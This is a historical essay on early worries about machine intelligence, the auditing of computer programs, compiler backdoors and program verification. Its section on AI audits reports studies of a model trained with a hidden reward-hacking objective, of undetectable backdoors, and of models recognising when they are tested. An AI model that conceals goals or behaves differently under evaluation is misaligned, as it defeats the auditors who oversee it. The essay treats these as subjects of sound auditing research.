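Green's outline lists the risks the group discussed:

- loss of freedom, as people transferred decisions to machines
- loss of control, because people could not understand complex systems
- networks that ran cities with no regard for human values
- help for political megalomaniacs
- tyranny within a democracy, through better methods of detecting, persuading and coercing people
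- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

The first two are close to takeover and dependence. The third is Wiener's problem of purpose applied to a city. The next two resemble Wiener's fear, after reading about Dubarle's machine to govern, that some people would use machines to control the rest. International competition makes the other dangers harder to deal with, because a country that expects its rivals to press ahead has a reason not to stop and inspect its own systems.

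The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad if people merged with intelligent computing systems and formed "mixed societies".

Michie described more fully in *Nature* how a city might become dependent. The group began with existing systems, such as industrial controls and programs that looked up stored information. It then imagined networks for services such as sewage, traffic, insurance, schools and hospitals, each useful by itself. Engineers would join these networks and later add the ability to plan and make decisions, borrowed from robots designed for space or the deep sea.

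Nobody in this story decides to hand the city over to machines. A hospital might connect its computer to the electricity network to get warning of power cuts, and a few years later the network might use the hospital's records to decide which streets to disconnect first. Both changes are sensible, but an error in a patient's address could now leave a street without power, and the electricity company's engineers would not think to look for the cause in a hospital. By then, switching off the connection might be dangerous too.

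Michie's three remedies in *Nature*, which ran from auditing programs to teaching their users, were all technical. Green's unpublished outline also contained political remedies, mainly against megalomaniacs. Governments might monitor and control access to large databases, and identify critical links in society where they could watch for abuse. However, a government that monitored all the critical links would also be well equipped for the democratic tyranny that Green listed. Green also suggested using computers to filter and validate new policy proposals.

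Michie's article left out the megalomaniacs, the tyranny and the international competition, so readers saw the most technical of the group's fears together with technical remedies for it. Those remedies have little to do with the risks he omitted. A program that explains how a ruler's computers work will not stop him from spying on his subjects, and may help him do it.

He also described benefits. Factories with intelligent machines might again produce individual objects instead of thousands of identical ones. Artists, composers and architects would have computer aids, and ordinary hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writing. Computers would also help older people learn new skills.

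At the end, all the participants signed a short conclusion for the foundation. It said that computer science and automation were already having important social consequences, and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to a significant degree. It did not call for another meeting or any other action.

Michie wanted to continue anyway. He applied for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others had shown little support for the idea. He then tried to arrange a conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find enough money or participants. He invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. In 1977 he raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad.

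### The Lighthill report

Michie was organising the meeting while his department was in trouble. Early in 1972, the Science Research Council, which paid for much of British university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, which he did in about two months. The August issue of the SIGART Newsletter (1973) reprinted reports from *Science* and the London *Times* on what followed. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, said he had asked one outsider for a personal view because he had not thought it possible to assemble a dispassionate panel.

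He divided the field into three parts, labelled A, B and C. A was advanced automation for industry, and C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He was cautiously optimistic about both. B was building robots, which was supposed to bridge the other two, and he thought it had little future. He wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. The Edinburgh group was the only university team in Britain that built robots.

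The council held back the report for more than a year before publishing it in 1973 with comments by other scientists. By that June it had also failed to renew the main grant for Michie's group, which it had financed since 1963. Michie said that the team was living "from hand to mouth" on money from the Continent. Eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers that the Edinburgh work was comparable with the leading projects in the United States. In July, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy debated Lighthill for a BBC television programme called "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage".

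### Was it too early?

Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their research. She points out that they spent five days speculating, with some success. In her view, they wanted to postpone action because they worried about their funding and had political and technical hopes that were themselves speculative.

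The dates partly support her view of Michie. He was writing angry letters about Lighthill in February 1972, four months before the meeting. His 1971 plans mentioned only threats, but by June 1972 the group was also listing benefits, which would help anyone defending a research budget. One of the three remedies proposed in *Nature* was more research of the kind several participants did for a living.

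But Michie, who had more to lose from Lighthill's report than anyone else at the villa, spent the next five years trying to arrange more discussion. If fear for his funding had made him want to avoid the subject, he would have dropped it after the meeting. The people who lost interest were mostly Americans and others who did not depend on the British council. American researchers did report that ARPA was becoming nervous about paying for basic research, but this was in the summer of 1973, a year after they had signed the conclusion. Powell herself says that more research is needed to establish how money and belief influenced each participant.

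McCarthy thought it sensible to wait because he expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies. Powell is right that this was also speculation, and optimistic. But McCarthy's position was consistent, and he had already set it out in April, in the remarks he prepared for the meeting. The words "too early to speculate" are weaker evidence than they appear, because Powell takes them from the same page of Boden's book that wrongly says McCarthy stayed away.

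A researcher could also list dangers and still think it too early to say what should be done about them. Michie later wrote that he would certainly support a temporary halt to machine intelligence research if it ever raised concerns like those about genetic engineering, where British authorities had backed a six-month moratorium. This suggests that he was prepared to accept limits on his work but did not think they were needed yet. On takeover, that was a reasonable view in 1972, when the best robots needed a long time to put together a toy car and about three-quarters of the researchers in his poll expected to wait more than 20 years for a human-level machine.

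The fact that intelligent machines seemed far off was a much weaker argument against worrying about dependence than about takeover. The group began its account of the city with conventional computers, and said in its signed conclusion that the social consequences of computing were already visible. Weizenbaum, in an article the participants had been given to read, described organisations that could no longer change or abandon their programs. Nobody needed to wait for intelligent machines before requiring a bank or a government department to keep proper records of its software and let an outsider examine them.

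## Auditing procedures for computer programs

Michie named auditing procedures for computer programs as a remedy for dependence but did not describe any. Accountants already had several. A company's auditors must satisfy themselves that its accounts are accurate, and by the late 1960s many companies kept those accounts on computers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) appointed a group to advise its members. The group's handbook on electronic data processing, *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), covered auditing both with the computer and without it.

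Mair (1971), in *New techniques in computer program verification*, listed five methods: auditing around the computer, reading the code, checking flowcharts, running test decks, and parallel simulation. He applied them only to business applications, such as payroll, and left out operating systems and programs that translate programming languages because he thought auditors lacked the technical skill to examine them.

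### Around the computer

An auditor who works around the computer treats the program as a black box. He takes documents such as time cards, works out by hand what the result should be, and compares it with what the computer printed. This is cheap and requires no knowledge of programming, but he must be able to trace a printed figure back to the documents behind it. In many systems he could not do this because the computer had merged the data during processing.

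The method also gives auditors little help when something goes wrong. In *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, Lainhart and Snyder pointed out that if a document goes in and nothing comes out, the auditor cannot tell where the system lost it. They worked at the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress.

Some frauds are also too small to notice in any single result. Mair described a programmer at a savings institution who rounded every depositor's interest down to the penny and had the fractions paid into his own account. If 100,000 accounts each lost half a cent on average, the programmer would gain $500 each time the institution paid interest, and the total paid out would still be correct. An auditor who recalculated the interest on 200 random accounts would have only a 1 in 500 chance of picking the programmer's account,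 and the other accounts would all be correct to within a cent.

### Test decks and dummy accounts

A test deck is a set of invented transactions, originally on punched cards, for which the auditor has already worked out the right answers. The auditor runs them through the client's program and compares its output with those answers. A good deck includes deliberate mistakes, such as a time card for an employee who does not exist, to test whether the program rejects them.

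The main weakness of a test deck is that auditors test only what they think of, and they often get their ideas from the program's own design. At one commercial bank, a test deck confirmed that every check in the instalment loan program worked as specified. A separate analysis of the loan file then found several accounts with negative balances, one for $30,000. Nobody had expected a borrower's balance to fall below zero, so neither the program nor the deck checked for it.

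The auditor also needs to know that he is testing the program the company really uses. A dishonest company could give him a clean copy and run a different program the next day. Lainhart and Snyder noticed a milder problem. Computer operators took special care with "the auditor's run", so it did not show how the system performed on an ordinary day.

Auditors could avoid this by putting dummy accounts into the live system, a method called the integrated test facility. They might invent an employee and send in his time cards with everyone else's. The test covered the whole system, including delays and lost records. But somebody had to stop the computer from printing a real cheque for the invented employee and remove his wages from the company's totals. Engineers could build in these controls when they designed the system, but adding them later might mean redesigning most of it.

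Lainhart and Snyder proposed a compromise that needed only two new programs. One separated the test transactions from the real ones soon after they entered the system, so that the same programs could process them on separate files. The other merged the two streams again near the end. But the first program identified test transactions by a particular combination of data, so anyone who knew the combination could write a program that behaved correctly only when it appeared. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, as American regulators revealed in 2015. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over.

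### A rule that affects one case in a million

Suppose a programmer hides a rule that makes an improper payment in one case out of a million, and that the auditor's deck contains 10,000 cases chosen at random. The chance that none of them triggers the rule is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

A deck of a million cases would still miss the rule about 37% of the time. The auditor would need about three million cases for a 95% chance of catching it. But a system that handled a billion cases a year would apply the rule about a thousand times.

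An auditor can do much better by asking what a dishonest programmer would want. If he tests the accounts of the programmers and their relatives, a few dozen cases might be enough. But this works only if he guesses the programmer's aim correctly, and it does not help him find honest mistakes, which could be anywhere in the program.

### Parallel simulation

In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a second program that does the same calculations as the client's program, then runs it on the client's real files. The computer compares the two sets of results and prints only the differences. This is like auditing around the computer, but a machine does the arithmetic, so the auditor can often check every record instead of a sample.

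Touche Ross, the accounting firm whose magazine published Mair's article, had a package called STRATA for this purpose. An auditor could learn it in a week. He described the files and calculations on printed forms, from which STRATA assembled the program. A simulation of one manufacturer's payroll showed that the company's program had prepared paycheques for laid-off workers because it never checked whether they were still employed. Other differences between simulated and company results were false alarms. One program appeared to deduct too much tax from some employees, but they had asked for the extra deductions.

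If the auditor reprocesses a whole year's transactions, the rule that affects one case in a million will show up wherever it changed a result he is checking. He will still miss a rule that has not yet taken effect, such as one set to start after the programmer leaves. He will also miss an error that arises because he and the programmer misunderstood the tax law in the same way. Mair wrote that hundreds of audits had shown parallel simulation to be the most reliable method and the cheapest wherever checking by hand would not do. He may well have been right, but the firm had an interest in saying so and he gave no figures for the comparison.

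### Reading the code

Mair thought reading the code was "of little value". The reader had to be both an auditor and a highly skilled programmer, and was likely to overlook anything obscure unless he already knew what to look for. Flowcharts, which show a program's logic as a diagram, were easier to follow. Companies seldom kept hand-drawn ones up to date, but by 1971 most computers could draw them from the program.

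Rare rules are much easier to find by reading a program than by testing it, because a rule that affects one case in a million takes up as much of the listing as one that affects every case. But even a small program can have far more paths than a person could follow one by one. Michie's second remedy, programs that understand programs, was partly an attempt to have machines do the reading.

### Equity Funding

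In March 1973, former employees of the Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company that sold mutual funds and life insurance, alleged that it had invented a large share of its insurance policies. The allegations brought down the company, which filed for bankruptcy early in April. The AICPA appointed a committee to decide whether auditing standards needed to change.

The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) dates the fraud from about 1964, when staff began recording loans to customers who had borrowed nothing. In 1969 they also began inventing life insurance policies. By the end of 1972, the company's insurance subsidiary claimed to have $3.2 billion of insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious. Across the group, false or inflated assets came to $143.4 million.

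The company made money from the invented policies by reinsuring them with other insurers, which took on the risk in return for the later premiums. It received about $80 in the first year for a policy with a $100 annual premium, but after that it had to pay the other insurers premiums that no customer was paying. If every invented policy stayed in force and the company had no other cash, it would have to invent 1.25 new policies each year for every existing one, multiplying the total by 2.25. The actual total grew more slowly, from $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion during 1972. Staff also recorded deaths and cancellations among the imaginary customers, partly to make the business look normal to the reinsurers.

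Newspapers called it a computer fraud, but the committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud". People made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce the supporting detail. When the auditors wanted a list of all the loans, staff printed the real ones repeatedly until they reached the total they needed. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. That left only 1,000 possible numbers, so even a list of more than 1,000 different loans would have contained repeats. Each line also had a matching file with genuine signatures.

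When the auditors wrote to borrowers to confirm their loans, the company's staff arranged for some of the letters to go to colleagues and friends, who confirmed loans that did not exist. To hide a $24 million gap in its accounts, the company claimed to own bonds held by a bank in Chicago. It rented an office there under a name very like the bank's, and one of its officers went to collect the auditors' letter to the bank. No letter came for several days because the auditors had forgotten to post it, and the conspirators feared that the post office had delivered it to the real bank.

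A test deck would probably have found nothing wrong, because a program can correctly calculate the premium on an imaginary policy. Parallel simulation would have used the same false files. The committee thought that ordinary auditing, with no special knowledge of computers, would probably have exposed the fraud. The auditors could have printed the list of loans themselves, with full names and numbers, and traced a sample of policies to the premiums customers had paid.

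This conclusion was convenient for a committee of the accountants' own professional body, which recommended almost no changes. But the methods the committee listed were simple and would have directly addressed the company's tricks. The committee also admitted that no audit can guarantee finding forgery, collusion or unrecorded transactions. In May 1975, a jury convicted three accountants involved with the company.

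### Automated decisions in the federal government

GAO's *Improvements Needed In Managing Automated Decisionmaking By Computers Throughout The Federal Government* (1976) dealt with mistakes rather than fraud. It examined programs whose decisions took effect without anyone reviewing them. In a typical example, a program orders more supplies whenever stock falls below a set level, and a person sees only the orders above $5,000.

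GAO sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies and received details of 128 automated decisionmaking systems, only some of those in use. These systems took more than 1.7 billion unreviewed actions a year, including payments of $26 billion and bills for $10 billion. At that volume, a fault in one action per million would affect about 1,700 actions a year. GAO's *Automated Decisionmaking and Computer-Related Crimes* (1977) adds that in 27% of the systems, nobody reviewed any of the output that led to action.

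The faults that GAO described were mostly simple. The Veterans Administration paid an allowance to veterans learning a trade, and the rate was supposed to fall every six months as their wages rose. A clerk had to enter code 77 on one form to trigger the reductions. Auditors checked 121 of these forms and found that 22 lacked the code. The program did not check whether the code was there, so it kept paying the highest rate, and the possible overpayments came to $700,000. At that error rate, a random sample of 20 forms would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one without the code.

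In another case, the Army's computer was supposed to send every order for radioactive items to a manager, who made sure that the customer had permission to receive them and knew the precautions. Of 86 such items, 29 had the wrong code. The computer filled at least 38 orders without this check. A later study found that the recipients could use the items safely.

Finding a fault did not always lead to fixing it. In 1969, Navy auditors noticed that cancelled orders still counted as demand, which led the Navy to buy and repair equipment it did not need. Officials agreed but did not make the correction a high priority until June 1974. GAO estimated the waste at about $10 million a year. Officials blamed the delay on disagreements and more urgent work. They also said the offices managing the stock had not pressed for a correction because lower demand could mean smaller budgets.

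GAO's evidence supports Weizenbaum's claim that organisations relied heavily on programs that nobody was checking. It gives less support to his claim that nobody could understand the programs, since people understood these faults easily once they looked. However, GAO took its examples from the agencies' own audit reports, which could include only faults that auditors had been able to find. The Navy took five years to begin a repair that it fully understood, so incomprehensible code was not the only reason organisations failed to correct their programs.

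Some agencies checked their programs regularly. The Social Security Administration randomly sampled its programs' decisions, and Air Force auditors reviewed selected systems before they came into use. But none of the nine internal audit groups that GAO asked had a list of its agency's automated systems, and some lacked the expertise to examine a program's logic. The groups usually audited each area of an agency's work every two to eight years, and many programs might never have been audited.

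GAO wanted independent reviews before a program came into use and regular checks of the program's decisions afterwards. A year later, GAO (1977) again found that internal auditors needed to do much more work on computer systems. EDP Analyzer (1977), a newsletter for managers of computer departments, reported that too many internal auditors still "audited around the computer", checking inputs and outputs without examining the programs.

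### Thompson's compiler

These methods all relied on software that auditors did not examine. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that the machine carries out. Mair had excluded compilers from the audit. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why this mattered in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program might be more important than trusting a statement that it contained nothing harmful.

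In his demonstration, he first changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added an instruction to accept a second password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change. He then made the compiler add both changes whenever it translated a compiler. Finally, he translated this version once and deleted both changes from the source code.

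After that, the source code of both the password program and the compiler was clean. But people used the altered compiler to translate each new version, so the changes carried over without appearing in anything a programmer would normally read. Testing would hardly help either. If the second password were eight random lower-case letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and 10,000 random attempts would have about a 1 in 21 million chance of finding it.

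Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" will protect people who use code they cannot trust. He said he could also have hidden the change at a lower level, even in the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be still harder to detect.

Thompson showed that such an attack was possible, not that it was common. Anyone able to read the translated instructions with unaltered tools could also still find the evidence there. The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a practical test. An examiner uses a second, unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered, the final version should match it exactly. The idea is much the same as parallel simulation. A match shows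 only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody must still read that code. The test also fails if both compilers contain the same hidden change.

### AI audits in 2025 and 2026

The source code of an AI system that learned from data mostly describes how to train and run the model. The model's behavior depends largely on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so reading the source code reveals even less than it did in Thompson's example. Most audits of AI resemble the methods of auditors in the 1960s, who supplied inputs and compared the outputs with what they expected.

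Some audits are simple audits around the computer. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. The ratio shows a difference that deserves an explanation, but not what caused it.

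The organisation of AI audits also borrows much from accounting. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, all of which American law already requires of large listed companies for their accounts. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. AI auditors also have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors use to judge whether accounts are correct.

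A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The register would help people find out who had carried out an audit and whether anyone had complained about the auditors, but not whether the auditors had seen enough of the system to judge it.

Companies and auditors disagree about how much auditors need to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model will miss faults they could find by examining its weights or training it further. They also wanted auditors to see documents and data from the model's development. Companies have good reason to protect the weights, since anyone who copied them could run the model. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises. In September 2026,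 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

One experiment supports giving auditors more access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only question the model, did not. There were few teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered more.

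An audit can fail even when the auditor has the model's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains certain simple kinds of model can hide a rule in them that no practical examination will detect, even if the examiner has the whole model and its training data. The proof depends on standard assumptions in cryptography.

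Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, without anyone programming them to look for particular data. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs with one transcript of each kind, the best model had rated the test transcript higher about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A model that can make this distinction will not necessarily behave differently in a test, but auditors can no longer assume it behaves the same way.

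## Programs that understand other programs

Reading a program can reveal a rule that affects one case in a million, but hardly anyone has time to read a million instructions closely. Michie's second remedy, research on programs that understand programs, would have had computers do some of that reading. Researchers were already attempting this. Some tried to prove that a program met its specification, a precise statement of what it had to do, and others tried to make a computer work out what each part of a program was for.

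### Proof by assertions

Turing suggested the basis for such proofs in a short 1949 paper, "Checking a large routine". The course slides *Software Specification* quote his proposal that programmers make "definite assertions which can be checked individually". An assertion states what must be true whenever the computer reaches a particular point in the program. Turing compared making assertions to writing down the carried figures when adding several long numbers by hand, which lets someone else check each column separately.

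Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names Turing's paper as one of three that started this kind of reasoning, along with papers by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flow of control. If the proposition before a command is true, the one after it must be true as well. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out axioms and rules for deducing what a program does from its text.

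One of Hoare's examples divides $x$ by $y$ using only subtraction:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y <= r do
    begin r := r - y;  q := q + 1 end
```

The program takes $y$ away from $r$ until $r$ is too small, and $q$ counts the subtractions. At the end $q$ should be the quotient and $r$ the remainder. Dividing 17 by 5 goes like this:

| Subtractions so far | r | q | r + 5q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
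| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes. A statement that stays true each time round a loop is called an invariant, and here it is

$$x = r + y\,q$$

It is true at the start, when $r = x$ and $q = 0$. Each pass keeps it true, because

$$(r - y) + y\,(q + 1) = r + y\,q$$

The loop stops only when $r$ is less than $y$, and the invariant still holds then, so $r$ must be the remainder. This short argument covers every positive $y$ and every nonnegative $x$, which is far more cases than anyone could test.

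The invariant does not show that the loop stops. If $y$ is zero, the program subtracts nothing and runs forever, and the invariant stays true. To prove that a program stops, Floyd looked for a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Here $r$ is such a quantity if $y$ is positive.

### The objection of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A published proof may be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Other mathematicians find such errors by reading proofs, explaining them to colleagues, devising new versions and using the results elsewhere.

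They argued that a proof about a program gets no such treatment because it is long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer must trust it blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues also thought that the method would not extend from short algorithms to real systems. A specification for division takes one line, but the specification for an operating system filled volumes that nobody believed were complete. A program that calculated the payroll of the French national railway had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. Programmers changed real systems constantly, and changing one line might ruin a program unpredictably. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after such a change, or that many small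 proofs would add up to a proof of a large system.

De Millo and colleagues also feared overconfidence. They compared Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, to the *Titanic*, because Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program ran. The designers' reason was that verified programs should not have any errors.

The *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article, printed a selection of letters about it that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many of the writers were delighted, including a manager who said it was the first article in the journal he had enjoyed since joining the association in 1973. Leslie Lamport of SRI International was not pleased, and compared an unproved program to a mathematical conjecture. He thought the association should ask anyone publishing a program to show that it was correct,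 as it would with a theorem.

Douglas Maurer of George Washington University replied point by point. He conceded that a proof can show only that a program satisfies its specification. Nobody can prove that the specification is what the users want, so someone must judge that informally. He expected verified programs to go wrong the way workers do when they follow every rule to the letter, which is Wiener's problem of purpose. For instance, a program might post a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had told it not to.

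Maurer also denied that proofs of large programs had to start from scratch. If a main program calls $n$ subroutines, he wrote, there are $n + 1$ proofs to do, and a change to one subroutine leaves most of the other proofs intact. But he admitted that some ways of passing data between subroutines made the proofs doubtful. His argument has the same strength and weakness as Simon's argument about nearly separate components.

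To show that people do get excited about these proofs, Maurer told a story about an 11-line program that sorts 100 numbers. It compares neighbouring numbers, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and then usually steps back to compare again. Its position $I$ in the list therefore moves both up and down, and a colleague could not prove that the program ever stopped. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting all the pairs in the wrong order, not just the neighbouring ones, and he rushed back. If $U$ is the number of such pairs, the quantity that always falls is

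$$2U - I + 99$$

When the program makes no swap, $I$ rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. When it swaps and steps back, $U$, $I$ and the quantity all fall by 1. A swap at the start of the list reduces the quantity by 3. The quantity starts at no more than 9,998 and can't go below zero, so the program must stop after fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

De Millo and colleagues answered that this proved their point. Maurer had kept thinking about the program because it was short and interesting, and they doubted he would do the same for a report-writing routine deep inside a Cobol accounts package. Maurer's own price supports them, since he offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 and agreed that the proof was not worth that much.

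Maurer's best argument was that nobody needs to read the proofs. Programmers once translated programs into machine instructions by hand. They distrusted compilers at first, for some of the reasons people later gave for distrusting verifiers, but by 1979 they simply used the compiler's output. Thompson's lecture five years later showed that this trust could be misplaced, though he did not suggest going back to translation by hand.

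Later experience supports each side in part. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recalled that a colleague of Harry Lewis at Harvard wanted to keep the 1979 paper out of an anthology of classics because it overreached. Lipton also recalled Lewis noting that hardware designers now use verification widely. Chip makers had a strong incentive to verify their designs after a division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in 1994. In software, an Australian team led by Gerwin Klein announced in 2009 that it had proved the correctness of seL4, the central part of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof and its supporting material had about 200,000 lines.

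The proof has 23 lines for each line of program, compared with 67 in the scenario De Millo and colleagues invented to make verification look absurd. They were right that the proof would be long, but wrong that an unread proof is worthless, because people read the theorem and the assumptions, and a computer checks the steps in between. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse.

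Klein's team also designed its program with the proof in mind. The organisations that worried Weizenbaum had programs that were not designed to be proved correct. Often nobody could state what those programs were supposed to do, and a program cannot be proved correct without such a specification.

### Recovering the programmer's purpose

Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973) described a different sort of checker. Ira Goldstein, one of their students at MIT, was planning a monitor that would observe a beginner's work and comment on why a program did or did not work. The monitor would need information about what people usually try to write and the mistakes they usually make, but not a complete theory of programming.

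Minsky and Papert's example was a program in LOGO, a language for teaching children, that prints a number, subtracts one and repeats. It never stops until a beginner adds a line that stops it at zero. He then changes the program to subtract two each time. Starting from 8, it prints 8, 6, 4 and 2 and stops, but starting from 7, it goes from 1 to −1 without reaching zero, so it never stops. A monitor could detect this by algebra, since $7 - 2k = 0$ has no solution in whole numbers. Minsky and Papert preferred to give it the fact that subtracting two never turns an odd number into an even one, because that is how a person would see the mistake.

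Goldstein's finished thesis of 1974 dealt with LOGO programs that drew simple pictures, such as a stick man. His system, MYCROFT, took a program and a description of the intended picture, which might require the arms to meet the body. It worked out which part of the program drew which part of the man, listed the requirements the drawing failed to meet, and suggested repairs, such as adding a turn before an arm was drawn. In the same year, Gregory Ruth, also at MIT, wrote a system that examined students' sorting programs. It used rules for generating acceptable versions of a sorting method and tried to derive the student's program from them, allowing for common errors.

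Both systems needed a description of what the program was meant to do before they could identify its method and its errors. They could help a teacher, who has set the exercise and knows the answer, but an engineer who inherits an old program may have no such description.

In 1975, Carl Hewitt and Brian Smith proposed a "programming apprentice", an assistant to expert programmers, who would record their purposes as they worked. For each module, the programmer would write one procedure to do the job and a second, called a contract, to check that the job was done. The apprentice would work through the program to show how each module relied on the contracts of the others. Someone who wanted to change a module could then find out what else the change would affect, which people working on heavily patched programs could not do.

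Charles Rich and Howard Shrobe had already described a similar assistant in an MIT working paper, *Understanding Lisp Programs: Towards a Programmer's Apprentice* (1974). They proposed a library of standard programming methods, and "purpose links" that would record why each piece of a program was there. Richard Waters joined them, and the Programmer's Apprentice became a long-running project. The group called its standard methods clichés. Good programmers use these methods repeatedly, so a computer with a library of them should be able to find them in other people's programs.

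### One small program, step by step

Johnson and Soloway (1983), in *PROUST*, used an exercise that shows how this can work. The program must read numbers until someone types 99999, then print their average, leaving out the 99999. Slightly shortened, a correct answer in the language Pascal is:

```
1  Sum := 0;  Count := 0;
2  Read(New);
3  while New <> 99999 do
4      begin Sum := Sum + New;
5            Count := Count + 1;
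6            Read(New) end;
7  if Count > 0 then Writeln(Sum / Count)
```

The computer first parses the text, or breaks it into its grammatical parts. It finds some assignments, a reading instruction, a loop with three instructions inside it, and a conditional instruction that prints something.

Next it extracts the control flow, the order in which instructions can run. Lines 4 to 6 run only while `New` is not 99999, and line 7 runs after the loop ends. It also extracts the data flow, which shows where each value comes from. The `Count` in line 5 comes from line 1 on the first pass and from line 5 itself on every later pass. The `New` in line 4 comes from line 2 on the first pass and from line 6 after that. From here on the variable names don't matter, because the flow would be the same if the programmer had called them `Apple` and `Pear`.

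The computer then compares this pattern of flow with its library:

| Standard pattern | What it looks like | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Reading up to an end marker | read before the loop, test for the marker, read again at the end of each pass | lines 2, 3 and 6 |
| Running total | start at zero, add a new value on each pass | `Sum` in lines 1 and 4 |
| Counter | start at zero, add one on each pass | `Count` in lines 1 and 5 |
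| Guard | skip an instruction that would not make sense | the test in line 7 |

Finally, the computer combines the matches into an account of the program. The total and the counter belong to the same loop, so dividing the total by the counter gives an average. The loop supplies the numbers and keeps the 99999 out of the total, and the guard prevents division by zero if nobody enters any numbers. The computer can now report that line 5 is there to count the numbers for the average in line 7. Someone thinking of deleting line 5 can learn from this what would go wrong.

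Suppose a student replaces line 6 with `New := New + 1`. If the user types 5, the program no longer asks for another number, but averages all the whole numbers from 5 to 99,998 and prints 50,001.5. Somebody might want that average, so the program is wrong only for this exercise. Johnson and Soloway therefore treated a bug as a mismatch between a program and its author's intentions. They guessed that this student had seen `Count + 1` produce the next whole number and had concluded that `New + 1` would produce the next input.

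### PROUST's test on student programs

PROUST, which Johnson and Soloway built at Yale, took a beginner's program and a description of the exercise. It used the description to predict which patterns the program should contain, instead of working upwards from the code. Its library included bad methods as well as good ones, because beginners use methods that would never occur to an expert. An earlier program, MENO, had looked for typical errors one at a time without analysing how the parts of the beginner's program fitted together, and it "failed miserably".

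For the main exercise, students had to write a program that read daily rainfall figures until someone typed 99999, rejected negative ones, and printed the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, the average and the maximum. One answer counted only dry days in the variable `Valid` and rainy days in `Rainy`, then divided the total rainfall by `Valid`. If a total of 12 inches fell on 4 days out of 10, this program would divide 12 by the 6 dry days and print an average of 2 inches instead of 1.2.

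This mistake has at least two possible explanations. The student may have meant `Valid` to count every valid day and forgotten to increase it on wet days, which would be a slip. Or he may have meant to count dry and wet days separately and add them, but left out the addition and used `Valid` for two different things, which would mean he does not know how to design a program. PROUST ranked errors by severity and chose the explanation with fewer or less serious ones, which here was the slip. The rule is sensible, but its result is a guess about the student that the program text cannot confirm or rule out.

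Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on 206 student programs, each the student's first version without syntax errors. It produced full reports on 137 (67%) and withheld comment on the rest because its confidence in its analysis was too low. The 137 programs contained 444 bugs, of which PROUST correctly identified 419 (94%) and missed 25. It also raised 32 false alarms, so about one in 14 of the bugs it reported did not exist.

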